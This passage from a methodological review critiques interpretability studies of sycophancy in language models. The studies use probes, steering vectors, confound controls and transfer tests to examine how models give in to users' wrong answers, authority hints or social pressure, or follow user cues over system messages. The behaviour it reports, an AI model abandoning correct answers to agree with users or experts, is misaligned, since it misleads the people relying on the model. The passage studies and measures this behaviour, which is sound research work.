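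Zeng concludes from these numbers that the model detects system–user conflicts more often but fails to settle them in the system's favour, while it settles social conflicts consistently. The gap between 6.52% and 71.01% is large and fits the behavioural finding that Llama obeys social cues more. "Detects" seems too strong, because opposite signs mean that one instruction makes the predicted token more likely and the other less likely, which can happen without the model representing that they conflict. The first token is also often a word like "The", which could begin a short reply as well as a long one.

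The measure also reverses the signs of both contributions when their sum, C₁ + C₂, is negative, because it divides by that sum. For example, contributions of −3 and 1 become shares of 1.5 and −0.5, so the instruction that counted against the token appears to have contributed more to it. The estimate of 25.61% is not very stable either, since Zeng's conference abstract gives 17% for the system–user prompts.

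### A steering vector that ignored roles

Finally, Zeng tried to make Llama obey the system message by shifting its activations toward those for majority prompts. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets of prompts' mean activations at layer 12, and Zeng added it at increasing strengths.

In one test, the question was "What is the capital of China?" The system message required fewer than five words, and the user asked for at least 30. Stronger steering made the reply shorter, as the system message required. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, stronger steering still made the reply shorter, although the system message now required at least 30 words. In a test with instructions about the word "like", steering produced 20 uses of the word when the system message required at least ten, and 339 when it required fewer than two.

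Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of role. However, when two instructions are opposites, nearly any change in the reply brings it closer to following one of them. A damaged model also tends to produce short answers and endless repetition. At the highest strength, the reply about Beijing was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." A random vector of equal length also shortened replies in one of the two arrangements, so damage is a plausible explanation.

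The experiment also doesn't test the probes. Their weights came from comparing obedient and disobedient replies within each set of prompts. The steering vector came from comparing two sets of prompts, so it also contains every difference in their layout. Its failure to strengthen the system message therefore doesn't show that the directions the probes found have no effect on the model's replies.

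### Whether models encode a speaker's expertise

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a conclusion about causes from their failure to find certain information. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"), and the models agreed with 63.7% of these opinions on average. In further prompts, the users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. The rate of agreement varied with stated expertise by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

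Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see how the opinion took effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with and without an opinion gave similar results until about layer 16. After that, the model came to favor the right answer only if the prompt contained no opinion. The researchers also swapped activations between the two kinds of prompt. Inserting activations from opinion-free runs cut agreement by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at Llama's last layer, layer 32. The model computes its answer from that layer's activation, so a swap there should change the answer whatever had caused the agreement.

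They explain the weak effect of expertise by arguing that the models do not encode it. Their evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects activations onto the few directions in which they vary most. In the projection for Llama's last layer, the three expertise levels overlapped, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.997 between their averages. Prompts with an opinion but no self-description formed a separate cluster, whose cosines with the other three were below −0.95.

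This is weak evidence, for a few reasons:

- Wang and colleagues did not train a probe to predict the level. A small but consistent difference can be easy for a probe to detect and still be invisible in the directions of largest variation.
- The cosines are not equal. Beginner and advanced prompts were furthest apart (0.90) and intermediate and advanced ones closest (0.997), which is roughly what one would expect if the model encoded expertise on a scale.
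- PCA subtracts the overall average first. With four groups of equal size, the group averages then sum to zero, so if three of them are close together the fourth has to point the opposite way. Cosines near −1 follow from this arithmetic.
- All four kinds of prompt contain an opinion. What sets the separate cluster apart is that its prompts have no self-description, and are therefore shorter, so the separation may well be structural.

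The extended version of the same work, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), contains results that fit poorly with the claim about expertise. When the prompts described the speaker in the third person, agreement was higher with advanced speakers than with beginners in all four instruction-tuned models, rising from 23.9% to 35.3% in Llama and from 23.5% to 34.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Of the three models without instruction tuning, two showed little change and one showed a 6-point drop. Even with first-person prompts, the rate differed by 7.2 points between beginners and experts in one model, Pythia.

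Other researchers have found much larger effects of expertise. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a wrong hint to medical questions and varied who gave it. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions that the models had answered correctly fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy fell less as the speaker's rank decreased. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, report a similar gradient across 11 models. In one of these, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a first-year student's wrong answer lowered accuracy by 2 points and a physician's lowered it by 36. Hu and Qu's expert panel also made every model in their experiment less accurate.

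Differences between the prompts could explain the disagreement. The medical hints describe a third person and follow the question, while the self-descriptions are in the first person and precede it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models, by up to 9.9 points. An apparent absence of a social driver may therefore depend partly on a structural factor, the position of the social cue in the prompt.

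Grammatical person may also matter. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how a prompt presents a false claim such as "the grass is purple". Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing an "unverified rumor" with "definitely" had a large effect.

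Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model encodes authority. A direction fitted on questions about states separated high-authority from low-authority prompts about countries with an AUROC of at least 0.995, and the reverse test gave 1.000. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the two models that supposedly do not encode authority. But Shih and colleagues varied the authority of a claim, not a user's stated expertise, so their result does not settle the question. A closer test would use the vector from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which is the difference between the average activations for self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and self-described novices.

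### Sentences that turn a model toward the user

Duszenko and colleagues came closer to labelling a cause. They studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In each conversation, a user described a personal worry, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts.

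They then cut the chain of thought after each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. The importance of sentence k is

Imp(k) = acc(k − 1) − acc(k),

where acc(k) is the share of correct answers when the model continues after sentence k. In a chain of thought that ends with the user's answer, a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor. A sentence that raises accuracy by as much is a correct anchor, and the rest are neutral.

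A linear probe on the final token of each sentence distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 84.6% in a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, 79.3% in Falcon-H1R-7B, and 76.1% and 73.8% in two Qwen-based models. It was 3 to 14 points better at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences than at distinguishing correct anchors from neutral sentences. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that sycophancy requires suppressing the model's knowledge, and that this leaves a trace. The sentences' wording could also explain much of the result, since a classifier given only the text did as well as the probe in one Qwen model and better in Falcon.

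The labels are causal in a limited sense, because they record the effect of a sentence on the answer but not the effect of the user's suggestion on the sentence. A model that gets a question right six times in ten will sometimes reach a wrong answer through its own reasoning errors, and some of those answers will match the one the user suggested. Running the same conversation without the suggestion would identify these cases.

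The counts also give reason to doubt that most sycophantic anchors "committed" the model to the user's answer. In the Llama-based model, 1,462 anchors occur in about 88 chains of thought, or roughly 17 in each. Each anchor has an importance of at least 0.5, but the importances within a chain of thought sum to its total fall in accuracy, which cannot exceed 1. If the counts follow the stated definition, accuracy must have recovered repeatedly between anchors.

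### What a failed probe can support

Duszenko and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and got accuracies of 55 to 68%, compared with 73 to 78% at the anchor. They conclude that the prompt does not determine sycophancy and that it builds up during reasoning. But 68% is well above chance. The accuracies at the anchor also suggest that the task was to distinguish anchors from neutral sentences. All the sentences in one chain of thought share the same prompt, so they also share the last prompt token's activation, and no probe could use it to tell them apart. A fairer test would use that token to predict how often the model ends up agreeing with the user over many runs.

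The other conclusion concerns Falcon, which combines a transformer with a component that carries information forward in its own internal state. Because the text classifier beat the probe, the researchers suggest that Falcon stores its sycophancy in that state. They add that probes at layers 21, 27 and 34 scored exactly 50%, but elsewhere in the paper they report 79.3% at layer 34. A probe scores exactly 50% when it gives every example the same label, which often means that the training failed. When the researchers used Falcon's activations to predict how far it leaned toward the right answer or the suggested one, a linear model explained 14% of the variance and a small neural network explained 58%, so the activations contain information that a linear method mostly misses.

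Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that an expert's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the correct letter from prompts without a hint, where the probes were over 90% accurate in Gemma-2-9B. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, accuracy fell to about 5%. Guessing would give 25%, so the probes were still detecting a letter, the hinted one. The probes had learned only how the answer is encoded without a hint, so to show that the correct answer was gone, the researchers would have to train new probes on hinted prompts and find that those fail too. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B worked out the right physiology despite the hint and then chose an option that contradicted it.

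If no method could recover a cue from the last token's activation at the final layer, the cue could not affect the next token. No finite set of probes can establish this, and it is easier to test for an effect by comparing the model's answers with and without the cue. Conversely, because Llama agrees with experts more often than with beginners when both are described in the third person, its final activation must carry some information about expertise, even if a PCA plot does not show it.

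A failed probe therefore shows only that a classifier of that kind, trained on that many examples, could not recover the label at that layer and token. The failure is more informative if the same method can recover a similarly subtle cue that is known to affect the answer. Wang and colleagues could have used the speaker's grammatical person for this comparison, since it changed agreement by 13.6 points on average. If a probe had easily detected grammatical person but failed to detect the level of expertise, they would have had some reason to think that the model represents expertise only weakly at that layer and token.

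## Confounds in probe studies and the controls for them

A probe can classify prompts accurately without detecting the property it was trained to find. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the presence of speakers, using positive examples with six lines such as "Person 1: The answer is B" and negative examples with the single line "The answer is B". The probe classifies held-out prompts perfectly. But the positive examples are also longer, give the answer six times and contain the word "Person", so the probe may be detecting any of these differences instead of the presence of speakers.

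A probe can learn other shortcuts from other datasets. It can learn a name if the authority in every prompt is Dr Chen. It can learn the topic if the pressured prompts are medical questions and the neutral ones come from a history quiz, or the template if every pressured prompt contains "I believe the right answer is". Features like these are confounds because they vary with the label and could explain the probe's success.

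A confound can contribute more to a probe's score than the feature the probe is meant to detect. Suppose naming speakers moves the activation by 1 along one axis, repetition moves it by 3 along another, and there is no noise. If the positive prompts have both features and the negative prompts have neither, their average activations are (1, 3) and (0, 0), so the difference-of-means probe has w = (1, 3). Positive prompts score 1×1 + 3×3 = 10, negative prompts score 0, and the threshold is 5. Repetition contributes nine of the ten points. The larger effect dominates the probe because names and repetition always occur together in the training data.

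This faulty probe passes a surprising number of the usual controls.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, train a new probe on them and test it on held-out examples with their correct labels. The new probe should score near chance. If it scores well above that, the original score may reflect imbalanced labels or a mistake in the procedure.

Shuffling the labels does not rule out any confound, because it breaks the labels' link to the repetition as well as their link to the speakers. The faulty probe would score 100% with the correct labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) shuffled their labels 5,000 times and found that their probe was far better than chance (p < 0.0002), but they argued that it had detected only the format of the questions.

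### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb because it has learned to recognise that word, without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. Then they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

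selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network is no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first, and barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but their higher selectivity suggests that they rely less on recognising individual words. Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer, but Hewitt and Liang compare it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

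A probe for authority could use a similar control. Suppose the prompts mention 20 job titles, ten of high status and ten of low status. With so few titles, a linear probe can usually fit any division of them into two groups. If it learns a random division as easily as the real one, the authority probe may have only memorised which titles are high status.

A probe can have low selectivity even when the activations encode the information being probed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the method to 25 language models. In the early layers of the English models, probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") were 80 to 100% accurate, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. However, a probe can do well on the control task only if the activations identify the word, so the results also show that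 word identity is easy to decode. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1).

Critics have also questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task without any training, by returning the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for a new one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so ranking probes by selectivity is risky.

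More importantly for social cues, selectivity does not detect confounds. If a researcher gave each question a random label, the labels would be unrelated to the number of lines in the prompt. A probe that detected only repetition could fail this control task but succeed at the real one, and so appear highly selective.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the prompt's words, without the language model's activations. It usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words or letter sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. If the baseline matches the probe, as it did for two of the models Duszenko and colleagues tested, wording alone could explain the probe's score.

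In the speaker example, the baseline would score 100% by finding the word "Person". This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the model fails to represent speakers. Every cue in a prompt is in its text, so an easy cue will be easy for both the probe and the baseline to detect.

A probe that beats the baseline shows that the activations carry the information in a more convenient form than word counts do. The probe could still be using a surface feature that the baseline leaves out. For example, TF-IDF largely ignores word order, so a TF-IDF baseline would be poor at detecting whether an expert's claim came before or after the question. The comparison is also fair only if the baseline receives all the text that the model received.

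### Holding out templates and topics

Researchers often split their prompts at random into training and test sets. If they generated 1,000 prompts from ten templates, nearly every test prompt will have dozens of near-copies in the training set, and a probe can score well by matching test prompts to those copies. Researchers can remove that advantage by training on nine templates, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each template has been held out once. The same method works for names, job titles and topics.

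It does not remove features that all the templates share. If every pressured template is longer than every neutral one, a probe that detects length will pass the test on each held-out template. The faulty speaker probe would also pass on new topics, since a chemistry prompt with six lines has just as many lines as a history prompt with six. (A stricter test uses a different kind of influence altogether.)

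### Residualising

Instead of changing the test set, researchers can try to remove the confound from the activations. They measure the nuisance variables f, such as the length and the number of lines, fit a regression that predicts the activation h from f, and subtract the prediction:

r = h − ĥ(f).

Then they train the probe on the residual r. If it still succeeds, the linear effects of those variables cannot explain its success. Unmeasured variables still could, and so could nonlinear effects of the measured ones. For example, length might matter a great deal up to 100 words and hardly at all after that.

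Residualising can also remove some of the signal that the probe is meant to detect. If the activation contains a signal for the label, and a nuisance variable has a correlation of ρ with the label, regressing out the nuisance variable removes the part of the signal that correlates with it and leaves only 1 − ρ² of the signal's variance. That is 75% at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.9 and 0% at 1.

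### The task-format study

Sahoo and colleagues applied this method to the claim that language models have separate representations for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets. They labeled the LogiQA 2.0 questions as deductive, the ARC-Challenge science questions as inductive, and the αNLI questions, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, as abductive. Probes on the last token of the prompt were near chance in the early layers and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

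The researchers then residualised the activations on the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation between the kinds of reasoning was entirely due to format.

Every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question is labelled deductive, so the dataset matches the label exactly and ρ is 1. If Qwen3-14B had a coordinate that was 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise, the regression would predict it perfectly from the dataset and leave a residual of 0. The probe would then fail even though the model represented deduction perfectly.

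The same holds for any signal that a linear probe could use. An ordinary regression on the dataset gives each dataset an average residual of zero, so all three labels end up with the same average activation. At zero weights, the gradient of a logistic probe depends only on the gaps between those averages. The gaps are all zero and the problem is convex, so the best probe ignores the activation and returns the label frequencies. (This is slightly approximate here, because the researchers used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates, and tested the probe on held-out items.)

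The design therefore guaranteed the drop to 33.5%. The drop shows that this dataset cannot separate reasoning from source, and it gives no evidence that the reasoning signal is absent. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version without the dataset variable to future work, but they don't take this limitation into account in their conclusion.

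The researchers' narrower controls don't establish that format was responsible either. The probe was still nearly perfect when they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in vocabulary, topic and difficulty, and perhaps in the reasoning they require. A classifier that used only the number of options scored 33.3%, and the researchers say this confirms that the feature is easy to exploit. But labelling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would score about 67%, so their classifier seems to have failed. It is also odd to treat response length as a nuisance variable, because a different kind of reasoning could itself produce a longer response.

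They also offer two pieces of evidence that don't depend on the residuals. For one, they matched each response's written reasoning to the most similar of three short descriptions of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The match agreed with the question's label 42.5% of the time, and they take this low agreement as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred responses, chance would rarely produce more than about 37%, so the responses do seem to differ somewhat between datasets. The measure may also miss differences that the short descriptions don't mention.

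The other is a steering experiment on up to 15 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The researchers added the difference between two kinds of reasoning's average activations at layer 32, and the model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly. Random directions of the same size gave 31.7% on average, and the reported p-value corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well:

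p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to outperform all 20 to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect, so its result is weak evidence that the direction has none. Correcting a wrong answer also differs from changing the kind of reasoning.

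The study's warning about mixed sources still holds and applies directly to probes for social and structural causes. If all the social prompts came from a conformity dataset and all the structural ones from a dataset of conflicting instructions, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting which dataset each prompt came from. No regression could then separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the type of cause.

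### Crossing the speaker with the repetition

A crossed design prevents this problem by varying each factor independently in the prompts. In the speaker example, the researcher would add the two missing combinations, a one-line prompt with a speaker and a six-line prompt without one. The table uses the same imaginary activations as before.

| Prompt | Activation | Score from the faulty probe (threshold 5) | Score from the crossed probe (threshold 0.5) |
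|---|---|---|---|
| One line, no speaker | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One line, one speaker | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Six lines, no speaker | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Six lines, six speakers | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |

The faulty probe gets both new combinations wrong. It classifies "Person 1: The answer is B" as having no speaker and six unattributed lines as having speakers, so its accuracy over the four kinds of prompt is 50%.

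The researcher can train a new probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt. The average activation is (1, 1.5) with speakers and (0, 1.5) without, so w = (1, 0). Repetition cancels out because it is equally common in both groups. Grouping the same activations by the number of lines gives w = (0, 3), a probe for repetition. The researcher therefore gets both a social probe and a structural probe from one set of prompts.

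Overall accuracy can still hide a failure on one kind of prompt. A model might represent a consensus among several speakers without representing a single speaker in the same place. The crossed probe would then detect speakers only in the prompts with six of them, scoring 100% on three kinds of prompt, 0% on the fourth, and 75% overall. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of prompt.

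Crossing also controls only the factors the researcher crosses. Prompt length, for instance, still differs because of the "Person 1:" labels. Writing "Line 1:" in the speakerless prompts would largely fix that, but the probe could still be detecting the word "Person". Testing it on prompts that use "My colleague" or "A user" instead would help rule this out. No study can cross every factor, because each additional two-way factor doubles the number of combinations.

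Behaviour is harder to control than a cue, because a researcher can decide whether a prompt contains speakers but not whether the model changes its answer. Suppose a model switches on 60% of prompts with six inserted lines and on 10% of prompts without them. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a probe that detects only the lines can predict switching with 75% accuracy, but within either kind it would do no better than a constant guess. A probe for switching therefore needs to be tested on each kind of prompt separately. Even a probe that passed this test would not be a probe for peer pressure, since most of the switching in Hu and Qu's experiment persisted without any speakers.

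### Probing judgments of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* combines several of these controls. The researchers asked whether language models represent five features that people consider when they assign responsibility or blame: whether a person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

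A probe that detects social pressure on a character in a story shows that the model can track that pressure, which is different from a social cue changing the model's own answer. The stories in one dataset can describe such pressure. In one of them, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings. A platoon leader knows that workers are inside one of them and chooses it anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model rates each character's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". The dataset contains 7,639 such questions in English and Chinese, and two psychology experts had given the same answer to every one.

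Some of the stories come from 11 templates set in eight kinds of situation, such as a traffic accident or a laboratory. The researchers trained probes on seven kinds and tested them on the eighth. The other stories are rewritten posts from a Reddit forum, which the researchers split at random into training and test sets.

The study tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on most middle and later layers scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and probes for intention and duty approached 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models. Foresight was harder to decode, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. In the three larger models, the real probes also beat a TF-IDF baseline at most layers.

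Another control compressed each activation into 64 numbers by random projection. The full activations generally gave better results, but this does little to rule out confounds, because compression can remove information from a confound as well as from a genuine signal.

The design is much better than one that takes each label from a different dataset, but a few weaknesses remain:

- The TF-IDF baseline used only the story, without the question. Characters in the same story can have different labels (the soldier knew about the workers and the general did not), and only the question identifies the character. The baseline could not tell them apart, so it was easier to beat than it should have been.
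- The main probes used the activation just before the model's rating, after the model had written out its reasoning. That reasoning might have stated outright that the soldier knew. The researchers checked this by training probes on the last token of the prompt, where average accuracy was slightly higher (73.8% against 71.1%), so the written reasoning cannot be the main explanation.
- Duty depended on the character's role in all 11 templates. A probe for duty might therefore detect supervisors and parents, even in a new kind of situation. Foresight varied within every template, which makes it a cleaner test, and its results were weaker.
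- The published accuracies pool the template stories with the Reddit stories, so they mix a strict test with an easier one.

The researchers also edited activations along the probes' directions, after removing the part that each direction shared with the probes for the other features. An edit passed if more than half of the ratings moved as theories of human judgment predict. This had to hold at p < 0.01 in separate comparisons with the unedited model, edits along a random direction, and edits along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, feature and type of rating passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. Edits for intention and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% depth.

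The paper cautions that its controls do not remove every correlation with wording or context. The five features also tend to occur together in stories, and the correction removes only the linear overlap that the other probes capture, so an edit along the "intention" direction may change something else as well. The p-values are calculated as if the questions were independent, but several questions can concern the same story, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than those values suggest.

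## Transfer tests across kinds of influence

Suppose a probe detects replies that give in to a user who writes "I believe the answer is B". If it relies on that phrase, it should stop working when the user argues for B or objects after the model has answered, whereas a probe that detects something more general about giving in to users should keep working.

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a probe on one condition and tests it on another without refitting the weights w or the constant b. With several conditions, the scores form a transfer matrix, where the rows are training conditions and the columns are test conditions. The diagonal contains the ordinary held-out scores, and the other cells contain the transfer scores. Some conditions are harder than others, so it makes sense to compare a transfer score with the diagonal score in the same column, which comes from a probe trained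 on the test condition.

Transfer tests vary in how much the test data differs from the training data. New questions in the same wording test only whether the probe memorised the old questions. Paraphrases test whether it depends on exact phrases, and a new dataset changes the topics and style of the questions. A new form of influence changes the pressure on the model, so only that test provides evidence about whether two influences share a representation.

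A transfer matrix is also more direct than the cosines Zeng used to compare probes for system–user and social conflicts. In the earlier example of two perpendicular probes, the first probe has weights (1, −1), so it returns s + 2n on the second set's activations, (s + n, −n). The transfer score would therefore be above chance even though the probes' cosine is zero.

### A frozen sycophancy probe

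In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) trained a probe on prompts in which a user endorsed a wrong answer, then applied it unchanged to other prompts. The scores are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the OpenBookQA dataset out of training.

| Test condition | Accuracy, original datasets | AUROC | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
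| Same wording, new questions | 99.4% | 1.000 | 98.3% | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrases | 99.5% | 1.000 | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 50.8% | 0.786 | 50.3% | 0.820 |
| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 51.8% | 0.752 | 52.0% | 0.800 |

The probe's accuracy barely changed with new questions, new wording or a new dataset, but it fell to about 50% with a new form of influence. Testing only on paraphrases would have made the probe look like a nearly perfect sycophancy detector.

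Shapira and colleagues supplied ready-made candidate responses and recorded the activations, so even the 99.4% result shows only that the probe can detect a sycophantic response once it is present, not that it can predict whether the model will produce one.

### Accuracy and AUROC under a shift

It may seem odd that a probe can have chance accuracy and an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but only the accuracy depends on the threshold. Suppose a new form of influence adds the same vector d to every activation. The probe's score before the sigmoid becomes

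w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d,

so every score moves by the same amount, w·d.

Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is −2 for non-sycophantic responses and +2 for sycophantic ones. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies 97.7% of responses correctly. Now suppose the new influence adds 4 to every score, so that the means become 2 and 6. The probe then labels nearly all responses sycophantic, including 97.7% of the non-sycophantic ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy falls to about 51%.

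The AUROC does not change. The difference between a random sycophantic score and a random non-sycophantic one still has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(4/√2) = 0.998,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving the threshold to 4 would restore the original accuracy.

The probe's threshold fails in transfer, but its ranking of responses also gets worse, contrary to the conclusion of Shapira and colleagues that it still ranks them correctly. A constant shift in the scores would have left the AUROC at 1.000. Instead it fell to between 0.752 and 0.820, so the probe ranks roughly one pair in four or five the wrong way round. If the scores are normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.786 means that the two averages are 1.12 standard deviations apart and that the best possible threshold would give an accuracy of 71% (68 to 74% across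 the four cells). A new threshold would therefore help, but it would recover less than half of the lost accuracy.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Steering experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) had separated agreement from praise. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked whether agreement divides further. In their factual prompts, a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In their opinion prompts, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant takes a more neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's false", and the model replies. GPT-5 labelled each reply by whether the model gave in.

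Baez and colleagues trained probes on the activation at the end of the reply, using 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each subtype and model.

| Model | Training data | AUROC on factual | AUROC on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
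| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half of each | 0.92 | 0.92 |

They infer that Gemma represents the two subtypes in much the same way and that Llama represents them more separately. Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, a vector from one subtype changed the rate of the other about as much as that subtype's own vector did. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 11 points, compared with 22 for the factual vector, and the factual vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector. Agreement between the two methods makes the difference between the models more credible, although both used the same conversations.

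However, the probes may have transferred in Gemma simply because they detect stock phrases that Gemma uses in both subtypes. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on Gemma's factual conversations and 0.91 on its opinion ones, nearly as high as the probes. In the published examples, Gemma's non-sycophantic replies to a factual and to an opinion prompt both open with "Okay, I understand you disagree". Training the text classifier on one subtype and testing it on the other would check this explanation, but Baez and colleagues report only its scores within each subtype. They do say that subtle differences in the datasets probably remain.

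The experiment also varies the subject of the disagreement but not the kind of cause. A user pushes back in every conversation, so even perfect transfer would not show whether the probe responds to peers, a textbook or a repeated line.

### Personas and types of pressure

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, claim that different kinds of social pressure engage different directions in a model's activations. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations in which someone presses for agreement in one of eight ways, including flattery, appeals to authority and group conformity. A system message assigned the model one of four personas: one that wanted harmony, one that sought approval, one that was anxious to avoid conflict, and a balanced one that served as the baseline. They call the first three "modes" of sycophancy.

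Probes on the last token of the prompt identified the persona with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. But each persona is a fixed paragraph, so a probe only has to detect which paragraph the prompt contains. Jain and colleagues contrast this score with the 57.8% accuracy of a language model that predicted the condition from the reply, where chance was 20%. The comparison is unfair because that model was given only the reply, while the probed activations also reflect the persona's description.

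The researchers were aware of this problem and wrote 80 more scenarios without personas. New probes trained on these distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own trigger: a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, a chance of promotion or status, or a hostile person who threatened a confrontation. A probe could get the right answer by detecting threats and promotions. The labels also record the trigger that the researchers wrote, not whether the model gave in to it.

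When Jain and colleagues applied the persona-trained probe directly to the 60 scenarios with a sycophantic trigger, it classified 45.0% correctly at layer 22 and 33 to 35% at the other layers. Guessing would give 33.3%. They then standardised the activations by subtracting each dataset's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Accuracy rose to 81.7% at layer 22 and to between 45 and 65% at the other layers. Much of the failure therefore came from an offset that the persona prompts had added to every activation, as in the worked example.

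The 81.7% result is the best evidence in the study that the probe detects more than the persona's wording, because the test prompts contain no persona. However, it is the highest result from six layers on a small test set, and the two datasets share some themes. For example, the descriptions of the approval-seeking persona and its trigger both mention recognition and belonging.

Subtracting the average, however, requires a batch of examples from the new condition, and it works properly only if the labels are about as balanced there as in training. In the worked example, suppose 90% of the responses under the new influence are sycophantic. The average score across all responses is then 5.6, and subtracting it puts the two class means at 0.4 and −3.6. The probe misses about a third of the sycophantic responses, and its accuracy is 69% instead of 97.7%.

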